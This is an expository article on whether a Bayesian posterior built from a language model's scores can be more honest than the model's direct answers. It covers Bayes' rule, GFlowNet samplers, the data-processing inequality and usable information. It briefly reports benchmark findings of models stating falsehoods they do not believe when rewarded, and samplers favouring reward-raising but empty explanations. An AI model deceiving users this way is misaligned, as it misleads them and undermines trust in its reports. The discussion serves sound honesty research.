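# Whether a Learned Bayesian Posterior over Explanations Can Be More Honest than the Network That Scores Them

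## What it means for a posterior to be more honest than its scorer

Bayesian inference weighs rival explanations of the same data by giving each a probability, which evidence raises or lowers. Some of its core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes. Traditionally, a statistician supplied the starting numbers from a model of the problem or from judgement. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can now supply them instead by scoring how plausible an explanation is and how well it fits the facts. Bayes' rule then combines the two scores.

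Whether a posterior over explanations can be more honest than the network that scored them has become a practical question. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, has proposed an AI system called Scientist AI, whose safety case rests on an honest approximation of such a posterior.

### Bayes' rule with two explanations

Write D for the data and h for an explanation, meaning a hypothesis that nobody has observed directly but that would account for the data. The prior, P(h), is the probability of the explanation before anyone considers the data. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of the data if the explanation were true. The posterior, P(h | D), is the probability of the explanation given the data, and Bayes' rule ties it to the other two, here in the form used by Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*:

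P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible explanation. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a lawn and the pavement beside it are wet in the morning. Either it rained overnight or the sprinkler ran, but not both. The month has been dry, so rain has a prior of 0.2 and the sprinkler 0.8. Rain would wet both the lawn and the pavement with probability 0.9. The sprinkler rarely reaches the pavement, so it would wet both with probability 0.1. Prior times likelihood is 0.18 for rain and 0.08 for the sprinkler. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives posteriors of about 0.69 for rain and 0.31 for the sprinkler, so rain is now the more likely explanation despite its lower prior.

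An explanation is usually a step towards answering another question, such as whether a car parked down the street is wet. If the probability that the car is wet is 0.95 given rain and 0.05 given the sprinkler, weighting each figure by the posterior gives 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.05, or about 0.67. This average is called the posterior predictive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, see a safety advantage in it. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, ordinary training may commit a network to either one, while the average still gives weight to the harmful possibility.

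### The network as scorer, and why it needs a sampler

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows how these probabilities can supply both the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule. For example, a story might begin "The cat was hungry" and end "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", with "She ate a mouse" as a candidate explanation for the change. The prior is the probability of the explanation given the opening, and the likelihood is the probability of the ending given both the opening and the explanation. The product of the two is the explanation's score, and the network that provides these probabilities is the scorer.

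Scoring one explanation takes little computation, but finding its posterior probability means dividing that score by the sum of the scores of every possible explanation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens, too many for any computer to score and add up. This difficulty has little to do with language. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is easy to say how probable wet grass is given rain, but much harder to say how probable rain is given wet grass, because the second calculation has to cover snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause.

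One way to avoid computing the denominator is to work with ratios, as *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does. The denominator is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when you divide one posterior by another. The ratio gives how many times more probable rain is than the sprinkler, but not the probability of either, which also depends on all the other explanations.

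The more general remedy is a sampler, a procedure or network that draws explanations in proportion to their scores. Given enough draws in the right proportions, a plain average over them approximates the posterior predictive without computing the denominator. Older samplers, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, start afresh on each question and can be very slow. Amortised inference moves the bulk of the computation to training, where a network learns to produce posterior samples or probabilities directly. Each new question then takes little computation. A definition of amortised inference in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) requires the learner to handle any input from the distribution it was built for, with no further training and no additional approximation algorithm.

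A network can learn to estimate the denominator of Bayes' rule from many noisy, easily computed examples, even when the sum over all explanations is infeasible to compute directly. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives a simple version of this method. It draws an explanation at random from the prior and computes its likelihood. A second network, which receives the data but not the explanation, is trained to predict that likelihood, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Because this network doesn't receive the explanation, its best prediction is the average likelihood over all explanations, weighted by the prior, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule.

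A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object piece by piece, such as a sentence token by token. Training pushes the probability of each finished object towards being proportional to a reward. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain that if the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network learns to sample from the posterior. They add that the quality of training depends on the computing power available for querying the reward rather than on the size of an outside dataset.

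More training brings the sampler closer to the posterior implied by the scorer's numbers, but it adds no new evidence about the world. The sampler can also add its own errors. According to *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), amortised methods lose accuracy and stability when the data-generating process departs from training conditions.

### Three meanings of "honest"

Whether a posterior can be more honest than its scorer depends largely on what "honest" means. It can mean accuracy, the agreement between a report and the world. It can also mean agreement between a report and what the network's own information supports, called reporting honesty here. *Representation Engineering* (2023) draws the same distinction, calling a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it believes, so an honest model can be wrong.

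*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It asks a model a factual question neutrally and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and checks whether the model's statement matches that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current frontier models, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

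Asking a model a neutral question is a convenient way to gauge its beliefs, but perhaps a shallow one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open-weight models. It compared how well the models' output probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with how well a simple classifier did so by reading the hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The classifier did better by a relative 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the true answer once in 1,000 attempts.

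So a network can encode a fact and still fail to report it. However, the classifier had learned from labelled answers to other questions. Its success shows that the information can be found with the help of labels, but not whether the network's ordinary outputs, including those that serve as priors and likelihoods, can reflect it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that incorrect beliefs can lead to the same choices as correct Bayesian ones, so good behaviour doesn't reliably show what a network believes either.

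Posterior fidelity, a third and more technical property, is agreement between a report and the exact posterior for a stated prior and dataset. This is close to what Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) mean by honesty in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor is honest if its outputs depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on anything the outputs might cause. They say that a predictor can be honest in this sense and still be wrong. The posterior itself can be mistaken if there are too few data, if the prior is bad, or if the model class is misspecified, meaning that no available hypothesis describes how the data arose.

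An invented case shows how these come apart. Many people believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains. Suppose a network's training text included both the folklore and the neuroscience, and that a reading of its hidden states supports a probability of 0.05 for the claim. When a user asks about it, the network returns 0.60, because the claim is so common in print. That report fails on accuracy and on reporting honesty. (Larger language models did at one time repeat popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones; Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed the trend.)

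We can now build a posterior from the same network's scores. The network gives the claim a prior of 0.60. The data are that people repeat the claim constantly, which the network gives a likelihood of 0.5 whether the claim is true or a catchy myth. The posterior is therefore again 0.60. A perfect sampler will reproduce this figure with complete posterior fidelity, and the report will be as false as before.

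Suppose the data are instead that injury to almost any region of the brain causes some loss of function. The network gives this a likelihood of 0.05 if people use only a tenth of their brains and 0.9 if they use all of them. The scores are then 0.03 and 0.36, and the posterior for the one-tenth claim falls to about 0.08. The prior is as bad as before, but through the likelihoods the posterior now reflects something that the network encoded but did not output when asked. This is the kind of gain one should hope for from a posterior, and it depends entirely on the folklore not having distorted the likelihoods.

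An answer can also have one of these properties and lack another. A network that had seen only the folklore could return 0.60 with perfect reporting honesty, even though the correct probability is close to zero. A faulty sampler that never drew the hypothesis that the claim is true would return zero, which is nearly right, but only because the sampler failed at posterior fidelity.

### The direct answer as the point of comparison

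Whether a posterior is "more honest than the network" depends on which of the network's outputs it is compared with. The natural choice is the direct answer, the probability the scorer gives when asked a question outright, without intermediate explanations. This can be compared with the posterior's answer to the same question. In Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two as an immediate "system 1" estimate and a "system 2" estimate that averages over sampled explanations.

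A network's direct answers can differ from the posterior implied by its own likelihoods. Imran and colleagues took conversational openings such as "My favourite author is", followed by William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and measured how far a piece of evidence about the speaker's taste moved the odds between the names. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds should change by exactly the log likelihood ratio, so plotting one against the other should give a slope of 1. In the ten models for which they list values, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48. The direct answers moved in roughly the right pattern, but less than half as far as the models' own likelihoods required. Larger models generally did better, but all of them had under 15 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant.

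A gap like this shows that the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they violate the laws of probability, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures such gaps, treating stated probabilities as observable commitments and making no claims about internal states.

The computed posterior is not always better than the direct answer. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of two hospital workers was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models' direct answers came close to the posteriors computed from their own numbers. But in at least 99% of trials they put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero, which forces the computed posterior to certainty whatever the prior. All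 210 of Claude's direct answers were 100% when it had to state its likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it stated them last. The 95% answer is less coherent but may well be more sensible, since it leaves room for an unusual nurse or a loose use of the word "surgery". Because the order of the questions affects the direct answer, that answer is well defined only once their wording and sequence are fixed.

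Direct answers from current models leave plenty of room for improvement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish scientific hypotheses that the evidence later supported from those it did not. Given one of each, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the supported hypothesis higher about 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. Yet the models' probabilities, judged by squared error, were not significantly better than quoting the base rate every time. A simple rescaling of the outputs afterwards fixed much of the calibration but could not improve the ranking. A posterior that only matched a rescaled direct answer would therefore offer little benefit for its extra computation.

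The comparison also has to hold the scorer fixed. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) works through a case in which a language model had to choose among three states. The model put nearly all its probability on a state that the prompt hinted at in two places, while a reference posterior that combined five pieces of evidence with the prior favoured another. The reference is clearly the better report, but its likelihoods came from an evidence model that the researchers had specified independently, so the case doesn't show whether the network's own scores would have produced the same result.

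One position is that a posterior inherits its scorer's faults. The network supplies every prior and likelihood, so an error that recurs in the same direction across explanations carries over into the posterior. The data-processing inequality limits the information that any later computation can recover from the network's scores.

The opposing view is that aggregation or enforced structure can remove or reveal those faults. Averaging over many explanations cancels errors that are independent across samples, and requiring coherence exposes contradictions that no single direct answer would show.

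## One true-or-false question: what the data-processing inequality rules out

The claim that a posterior inherits its scorer's limits is easiest to test on a single true-or-false question. Suppose that someone who hasn't looked up the answer, T, would give "true" and "false" equal probability. Training turns data into a network's parameters, θ, and some procedure then turns the parameters into a report, R. The procedure could simply ask the network directly, or it could score thousands of explanations and average over them.

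### Mutual information and a short proof

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, after someone has read the report. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, writes as

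I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the report and the truth are statistically independent.

The data-processing inequality applies to a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Here the chain is

T → training data → θ → R

so anyone who already had θ would learn nothing more about T from R. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use the same chain from the truth to the trained model. They group the random elements of training and text generation, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, into a separate variable that carries no information about the truth. A sampler's random draws are of the same kind, so drawing more explanations doesn't break the chain.

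According to the inequality, information about T cannot increase from one step to the next:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; θ) ≤ I(T; training data)

The proof takes a few lines. Consider the information that θ and R together carry about T. The chain rule for mutual information lets us count it in either order, starting with θ or starting with R:

I(T; θ, R) = I(T; θ) + I(T; R | θ)

I(T; θ, R) = I(T; R) + I(T; θ | R)

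The term I(T; R | θ) is what the report adds for someone who already has the parameters, and in a Markov chain that is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

I(T; R) = I(T; θ) − I(T; θ | R)

Since I(T; θ | R) cannot be negative, I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; θ). The same argument, one step earlier, covers the training data.

The subtracted term is the exact amount of information lost, which a reader of the report would still gain by seeing the parameters. If it is zero, the report is called a sufficient statistic. For example, if a coin has one of two known biases, the number of heads in a series of tosses carries as much information about which bias it has as the full sequence does. A posterior can do no better than to be sufficient in this sense.

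### A signal that is right 80% of the time

Suppose that everything the parameters encode about T amounts to one signal, which matches the truth with probability 0.8 whether the truth is "true" or "false". Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, the formula for its mutual information is 1 − h(δ) in bits, where δ is the error rate and h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For an error rate of 0.2,

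h(0.2) = 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722

so the signal carries 1 − 0.722, or 0.278 bits, about T.

Bayes' rule turns a signal of "true" into a posterior of 0.8, and no further processing can justify a posterior of 0.9. Reading the signal a thousand times adds no information, because each reading is a copy of the same signal. Careless processing, however, loses information. If a procedure flips the signal at random in a tenth of cases, the report is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time and carries 0.173 bits.

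Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani proves from the same chain, turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If a guess between two answers has error rate e, then h(e) must be at least H(T | θ), which is 0.722 here. Any report that draws only on these parameters therefore has an error rate between 0.2 and 0.8, so it can be neither right nor wrong more than 80% of the time.

### How errors in the scores reach the posterior

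The inequality holds for every possible procedure, so it gives no formula for the error in any particular posterior. Bayes' rule does. Take two explanations, h₁ and h₂, and observations d₁ to dₙ that together make up the data D to be explained. The denominator cancels when we compare the explanations, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log [P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D)] = log [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] + Σᵢ log [P(dᵢ | h₁) / P(dᵢ | h₂)]

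If the observations depend on one another, each likelihood should also take the earlier observations as given.

Now let the scorer be wrong. Write a(h) for the error in its log prior for explanation h, and bᵢ(h) for the error in its log likelihood for observation i. Subtracting the correct log-odds from the scorer's gives

error in the posterior log-odds = [a(h₁) − a(h₂)] + Σᵢ [bᵢ(h₁) − bᵢ(h₂)]

The right-hand side contains only differences between explanations, so an error common to all of them cancels, however large it is. Any error in the differences themselves remains in full.

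In the example of the wet lawn and pavement, the scores were 0.18 for rain and 0.08 for the sprinkler, so the odds were 2.25 to 1 in favour of rain. If the scorer wrongly halves both likelihoods, the scores become 0.09 and 0.04, but the odds remain 2.25 to 1 and the posterior for rain is still 0.69. If it halves only the likelihood under rain, the scores become 0.09 and 0.08, the odds halve to 1.125 to 1, and the posterior for rain drops to 0.53.

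Language models are prone to relative errors when they score explanations. Because each extra token lowers the probability of a passage, a long-winded version of an explanation will usually get a lower prior than a terse one, even if the two are equally plausible. A familiar explanation may also get a higher prior than an unfamiliar one because people write about it more. Errors in the prior and the likelihoods can offset one another, but a small relative error that recurs in the same direction grows with the number of observations. A sampler adds another relative error if it draws one explanation more often than its score warrants.

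A posterior can be numerically wrong in this way without having lost any information. If a scorer always halves the odds on rain, doubling them restores the right posterior, though someone has to know that the correction is needed. No information is lost because relabelling the values of a variable one-to-one leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged (MIT OpenCourseWare notes).

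### A reporter that inverts everything

A reporter that always states the opposite of the 80% signal is right only 20% of the time, the lowest accuracy that Fano's inequality allows. Yet its reports carry 0.278 bits about T, as much as faithful reports would, because h(0.8) equals h(0.2). A reader who knows about the inversion can flip every report and be right 80% of the time.

The inequality therefore rules out a report with more than 0.278 bits of information about T, but it allows a posterior that is much more honest than the network's usual answers. If training has taught a network to agree with its users or repeat popular errors, its answers may fall well short of what its parameters support, and the inequality does not prevent a better procedure from closing that gap.

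The difficulty is knowing when to flip. Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that the reporter is faithful and that it inverts. A report of "true" is then just as probable when T is false as when T is true, so the report gives this reader no information about T. Once the reader learns which kind of reporter it is, the report provides 0.278 bits. In a starker example from Tulsiani, one of two independent coin tosses gives no information about the other, but anyone who knows whether they match can work out either one from the other.

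A few questions with known answers can help show whether the reporter is faithful or inverting. Each right answer multiplies the odds that it is faithful by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, a reporter that gets four out of five right is 64 times as likely to be faithful as inverting. The known answers come from outside the network, but they concern other questions, so they carry no information about T on their own. They can restore at most the signal's 0.278 bits. Gekhman and colleagues similarly used labels to train a classifier to read a network's hidden states.

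A real network is unlikely to invert everything. Its reports might be accurate about chemistry but reflect folklore about the brain. Known answers about chemistry could then make a reader more confident in the reports about the brain, which are the ones that need correcting.

### Why the direct answer sets no ceiling

The direct answer, A, and the answer from the posterior, R, are both computed from the parameters θ. The inequality therefore gives I(T; A) ≤ I(T; θ) and I(T; R) ≤ I(T; θ), but it does not determine whether A or R carries more information about T. The direct answer would limit the posterior's answer only if the posterior were computed from the direct answer alone. A posterior over explanations instead uses the network's priors and likelihoods, which are different outputs and may reflect different parts of what the network encodes.

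Those scores set a ceiling of their own. A sampler that sees the network only through its scores obeys

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; scores) ≤ I(T; θ)

so a fact that the hidden states encode, but that never influences a prior or a likelihood, cannot reach the posterior.

Suppose we want to know whether this morning's ferry was cancelled, which we call y. Asked outright, the scorer gives y a probability of 0.4. Let a be the explanation that there was a storm overnight. The same scorer gives P(a) = 0.9, P(y | a) = 0.95 and P(y | not a) = 0.1. Averaging over whether there was a storm gives

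P(y) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865

The network has thus produced two figures for the same event, 0.4 and 0.865. A coherence check would reveal the conflict but wouldn't show which figure to keep.

If only one score were changed, then for 0.4 to be correct, the probability of a storm would have to be about 0.35 instead of 0.9, or the probability of a cancellation given a storm about 0.43 instead of 0.95. Changing P(y | not a) alone would not be enough, because the possibility of a storm already contributes 0.855. So anyone who trusts the scorer on how likely a storm is, and on how likely a storm is to cause a cancellation, should reject the direct answer.

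The direct answer might also deserve more trust. The network's training data may contain many alarming forecasts and few weather records, so that it overstates the chance of a storm, while its direct answer reflects how rarely this ferry is cancelled. The estimate built from the parts, 0.865, is closer to the correct probability than the direct answer of 0.4 only if the correct probability is above about 0.63. Breaking a question into parts helps when the network has better information about the parts than about the whole, which one could check against the harbour's wind log but not by applying Bayes' rule. If the log records a storm, the scorer's likelihood puts the chance of cancellation at 0.95, and if it records a calm night, at 0.1.

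### Observations from outside the chain

The wind log isn't part of the network. Write S for an outside observation like this, and let the report depend on both θ and S. The bound of Li and colleagues for such cases, in the notation used here, is

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; θ, S) = I(T; θ) + I(T; S | θ)

The last term is what the observation adds to the information already in the parameters.

Suppose S is another signal that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of those in the first. It adds 0.18 bits rather than 0.278, because the first signal has already removed some of the uncertainty, and the total comes to 0.46 bits. The signals agree 68% of the time, and the posterior for the answer they agree on is then 0.94. When they disagree, the posterior for each answer is 0.5. Someone who has to choose between "true" and "false" is still right only 80% of the time, but the second signal lets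 them distinguish reliable answers from those no better than chance, which matters a great deal if the report is a probability.

Li and colleagues use the bound to explain why training a language model on its own output sometimes works and sometimes ruins it. If no outside signal enters, each round of training is another step along a Markov chain, so information about the truth cannot increase. They describe a judge model that had to infer its own criteria for good answers and then learned from its earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers themselves had not changed. They give no figures for this, so it is an illustration more than a measurement. They credit the success of systems trained with proof checkers and program tests to the extra term in the bound, which accounts for outside signals.

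Their examples of outside signals include frozen judges, which are models that grade another model's output while their own parameters stay fixed. Freezing a judge usefully prevents it from drifting, but gives it no new information. If the judge is a copy of the original network, everything that later training produces is derived from the original parameters, so it cannot contain more information about T than they do. The same limit applies to a sampler that learns from a fixed scorer, though its training may recover information that the scorer's direct answers left out.

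The inequality holds only trivially for questions that a proof or program run can settle, such as whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. The question determines its own answer, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it. The entropy of T would be zero, and so would its mutual information with every other variable in the chain. A procedure that tests the number for factors works from the question itself, without using θ, so its report does not depend on the parameters alone. Yet any real network or person would learn something from the test, and describing what they learn requires a measure of information that takes computation into account.

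### Information that computation makes usable

Limits on mutual information do not determine how much of the available information anyone can use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that, with finite resources, different representations and search procedures give access to different parts of the same information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a definition. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor takes an input X, or no input at all, and returns probabilities for T. The V-entropy H_V(T | X) is the lowest average surprise, meaning the average of −log(probability given to the actual answer), that any predictor in the family achieves. The usable information, or V-information,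 is the improvement that the input brings:

I_V(X → T) = H_V(T | no input) − H_V(T | X)

Usable information is never negative because the predictors must be able to ignore the input. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information, as a stairwell lamp with two switches shows. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. The two positions together determine whether the lamp is on, so they carry 1 bit about it. But suppose an observer can only give each switch a weight and add the weights up, as a logistic regression does. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. A small computation that outputs whether the switches differ raises it to 1 bit without any new observation. Xu and colleagues make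 the same point with encrypted messages. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it lets a reader predict much more about them.

Their theory breaks the data-processing inequality for usable information but leaves the original ceiling in place. Restricting the predictors can only increase the uncertainty that remains after seeing the input. So if the family includes every constant probability, usable information can never exceed mutual information. For any processing step t,

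I_V(t(X) → T) ≤ I(t(X); T) ≤ I(X; T)

If a user can extract only 0.05 of the 0.278 bits in a scorer, a posterior might help them get close to 0.278, but not beyond it.

Usable information can also be measured. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from samples, with an error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, provided that the family of predictors is not too complex. With enough questions whose answers are known, a researcher could compare how much usable information a direct answer and a posterior each provide. The result would depend a good deal on the choice of family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form can carry plenty of information in total but little that a simple predictor can use.

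### Epiplexity and the cost of finding an explanation

The definition of V-information limits the computation needed to run a predictor, but not the computation needed to find it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to this. They also observe that the earlier paper doesn't explicitly prove that usable information violates the data-processing inequality. Their own framework puts one limit on both kinds of computation. Among all programs that can generate data and calculate its probability within a time limit B, let P* be the one that minimises

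length of P in bits + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the program's description, and the second is the length of the data's description with the program's help. Epiplexity, S_B(X), is the length of P*. It measures the structure that a learner with that much computing time can find in the data. Time-bounded entropy, H_B(X), is the second term at P*. It measures what still looks random to such a learner.

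Computation can raise both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast algorithm can tell from true randomness. The string's ordinary entropy remains k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to n. Its epiplexity is close to zero because it contains nothing a fast learner could learn.

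To study structure that can be learned, they trained language models on cellular automata, in which a short fixed rule updates a row of cells at each step. The models were given a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced patterns that the models learned almost immediately, and another produced apparent noise on which they made no progress. With a third, called rule 54, the models kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally simple to write down. AlphaZero is a larger example of the same kind, since it learned superhuman chess from only the rules and games against itself.

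Epiplexity, however, measures how much structure a model learns, whatever that structure is about, so it does not measure honesty. A network trained on astrology books would learn a lot of structure about how planets supposedly affect temperament, but none of it would be true. Epiplexity is also not easy to train for. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the two ways of estimating it naturally gives the low-compute signal for each batch of data that gradient training needs.

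Another result from Finzi and colleagues, about one-way permutations, applies more directly to posteriors. These functions shuffle the strings of n bits in a way that is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though modern cryptography relies on closely related assumptions. If a random string x is the explanation and its shuffled version f(x) is the data, a fast model can have an accurate prior, because every string is equally likely, and an accurate likelihood, because f is quick to compute. But when the model directly estimates the probability of x given f(x), its answers must conflict with Bayes' rule for at least one string, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

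The direct answer here is an honest mistake, caused by the model's lack of computing power. The posterior defined by the model's own scores is exactly right, since it gives all its probability to the one string that f turns into the data. But no fast program can sample from that posterior, because it would also be a fast way to reverse f, which the assumption rules out. This includes the trained samplers used in amortised inference.

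Finzi and colleagues found a milder version of this asymmetry in practice. They trained models on rule 30, another cellular automaton, which is widely thought to be hard to run backwards. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the later state from the earlier one, but never when predicting the earlier state from the later one. In a related experiment, the models had to predict the outcome with some of the starting bits hidden. The computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as one would expect if they were in effect trying every combination. Everyday explanations are seldom so hard to find, since anyone who has seen both rain and wet pavement can guess one from the other. Experiments have to settle how near a sampler can get to the posterior for explanations like these.

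## A language model trained to sample its own explanations

Hu and colleagues ran the simplest experiment of this kind in 2023. They used a language model as the scorer and trained a copy of it to sample explanations in proportion to the original's scores. Their largest model had about 6 billion parameters, which is small today, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The experiments remain useful because the researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

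### How a GFlowNet builds an explanation

Write x for the question, h for the explanation and y for the answer. The reward for an explanation is the scorer's joint probability of the three texts in sequence:

R(h) = P(x, h, y) = P(x) × P(h | x) × P(y | x, h)

The first factor is the same for every explanation of a given question, and the other two are the prior and the likelihood, so the sampler's target is the posterior.

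The sampler, q, writes one token at a time and can stop after any of them. Let s be the text so far and s′ a longer text that begins with s. Training aims at this balance condition:

R(s) × q(s′ | s) × q(stop | s′) = R(s′) × q(stop | s)

Here q(s′ | s) is the probability of adding the tokens that turn s into s′. Suppose the explanation "It rained" has a reward of 0.06 and "It rained overnight" has a reward of 0.03. After "It rained", the sampler stops with probability 0.6 and adds "overnight" with probability 0.3. It always stops after "overnight". The left side is 0.06 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.018 and the right side is 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the condition holds. The sampler finishes with the shorter explanation twice as often as with the longer one, which matches the ratio of their rewards.

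Every explanation extends the empty text, so if the condition holds throughout, it fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two explanations without requiring a sum over all of them. The training loss squares the logarithm of the ratio between the condition's two sides and sums the results over every pair of stopping points within an explanation.

A large enough network could satisfy the condition for all explanations at once, so the training examples need not come from the sampler. Hu and colleagues trained on a mix of fresh draws from the sampler, draws made with more randomness, and a store of earlier explanations. They could also seed this store with promising explanations, which mattered a great deal.

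Ordinary reinforcement learning instead pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest reward. To show the difference, Hu and colleagues prompted a model for random integers between 0 and 100. The untrained model strongly favoured some numbers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, trained it to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because all valid numbers earned the same reward and so nothing pushed the model towards the rare ones. GFlowNet training cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001, where zero is a perfect match. A sampler can therefore come very close to its target when there are so few possible outputs.

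### Where the gains came from

In the question-answering experiments, the sampler received only the question, because it has to work without the answer on unseen questions. Its training reward did include the correct answer, so it learned to favour the kinds of explanation that had made correct answers probable on the training questions. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes this as replacing the model's own distribution over reasoning with one that puts more weight on reasoning that leads to the true answer. An improvement over answering directly could therefore come from the training labels, from a better search for explanations, or from summing over several explanations.

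The classification experiment comes closest to separating these. The task was to decide whether a film review was objective or subjective. Answering directly, without examples, the model was right 51.7% of the time, barely above chance. Hu and colleagues then used 10, 20 or 50 labelled reviews. Their sampler wrote ten short explanations for each new review, the scorer answered once after each, and they took the majority answer. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

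| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on the labels | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| Trained sampler, seeded, with voting | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Trained sampler, no seeding, with voting | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| Trained sampler, no seeding, no voting | 63.9 | 65.9 | 75.4 |

The fairest comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same labels to answer directly. The seeded sampler was 7 points better with 10 labels and 12 points better with 20, but 2 points worse with 50. Without seeding, it lost its advantage. The seeds were candidate explanations that Hu and colleagues got by prompting the language model itself in reverse. They made good explanations easier to find without adding further human knowledge about the reviews. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of voting over ten explanations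 only without seeding, where it added 1 to 3 points, in some cases less than the variation between training runs.

The explanations were not very illuminating. In the version trained on 50 labels, the most common explanation for subjective reviews was that the review was "about a movie review", which made up 26% of samples, compared with 7% for objective reviews. It is a poor reason for either label, but it evidently raised the probability the scorer gave to the word "subjective", and the reward measures only the label's probability.

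In the arithmetic experiment, an explanation was a series of simple calculations, such as 9 + 4 followed by 13 − 8, that a calculator evaluated one at a time. The training data were 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked solutions used as seeds. The trained sampler solved 75.4% of problems with four numbers, compared with 19.6% for supervised fine-tuning, 13.7% for PPO and 21% for a prompt containing 20 worked examples. On problems with five numbers, which were longer than any in training, it scored 40.7%, and none of the alternatives exceeded 13%.

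Most of this success depended on the worked solutions. When Hu and colleagues left them out, accuracy on four-number problems fell from 75.4% to 5.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 6.4%. The 1,000 correct answers were still available, but the sampler rarely found a sequence of steps it could learn from.

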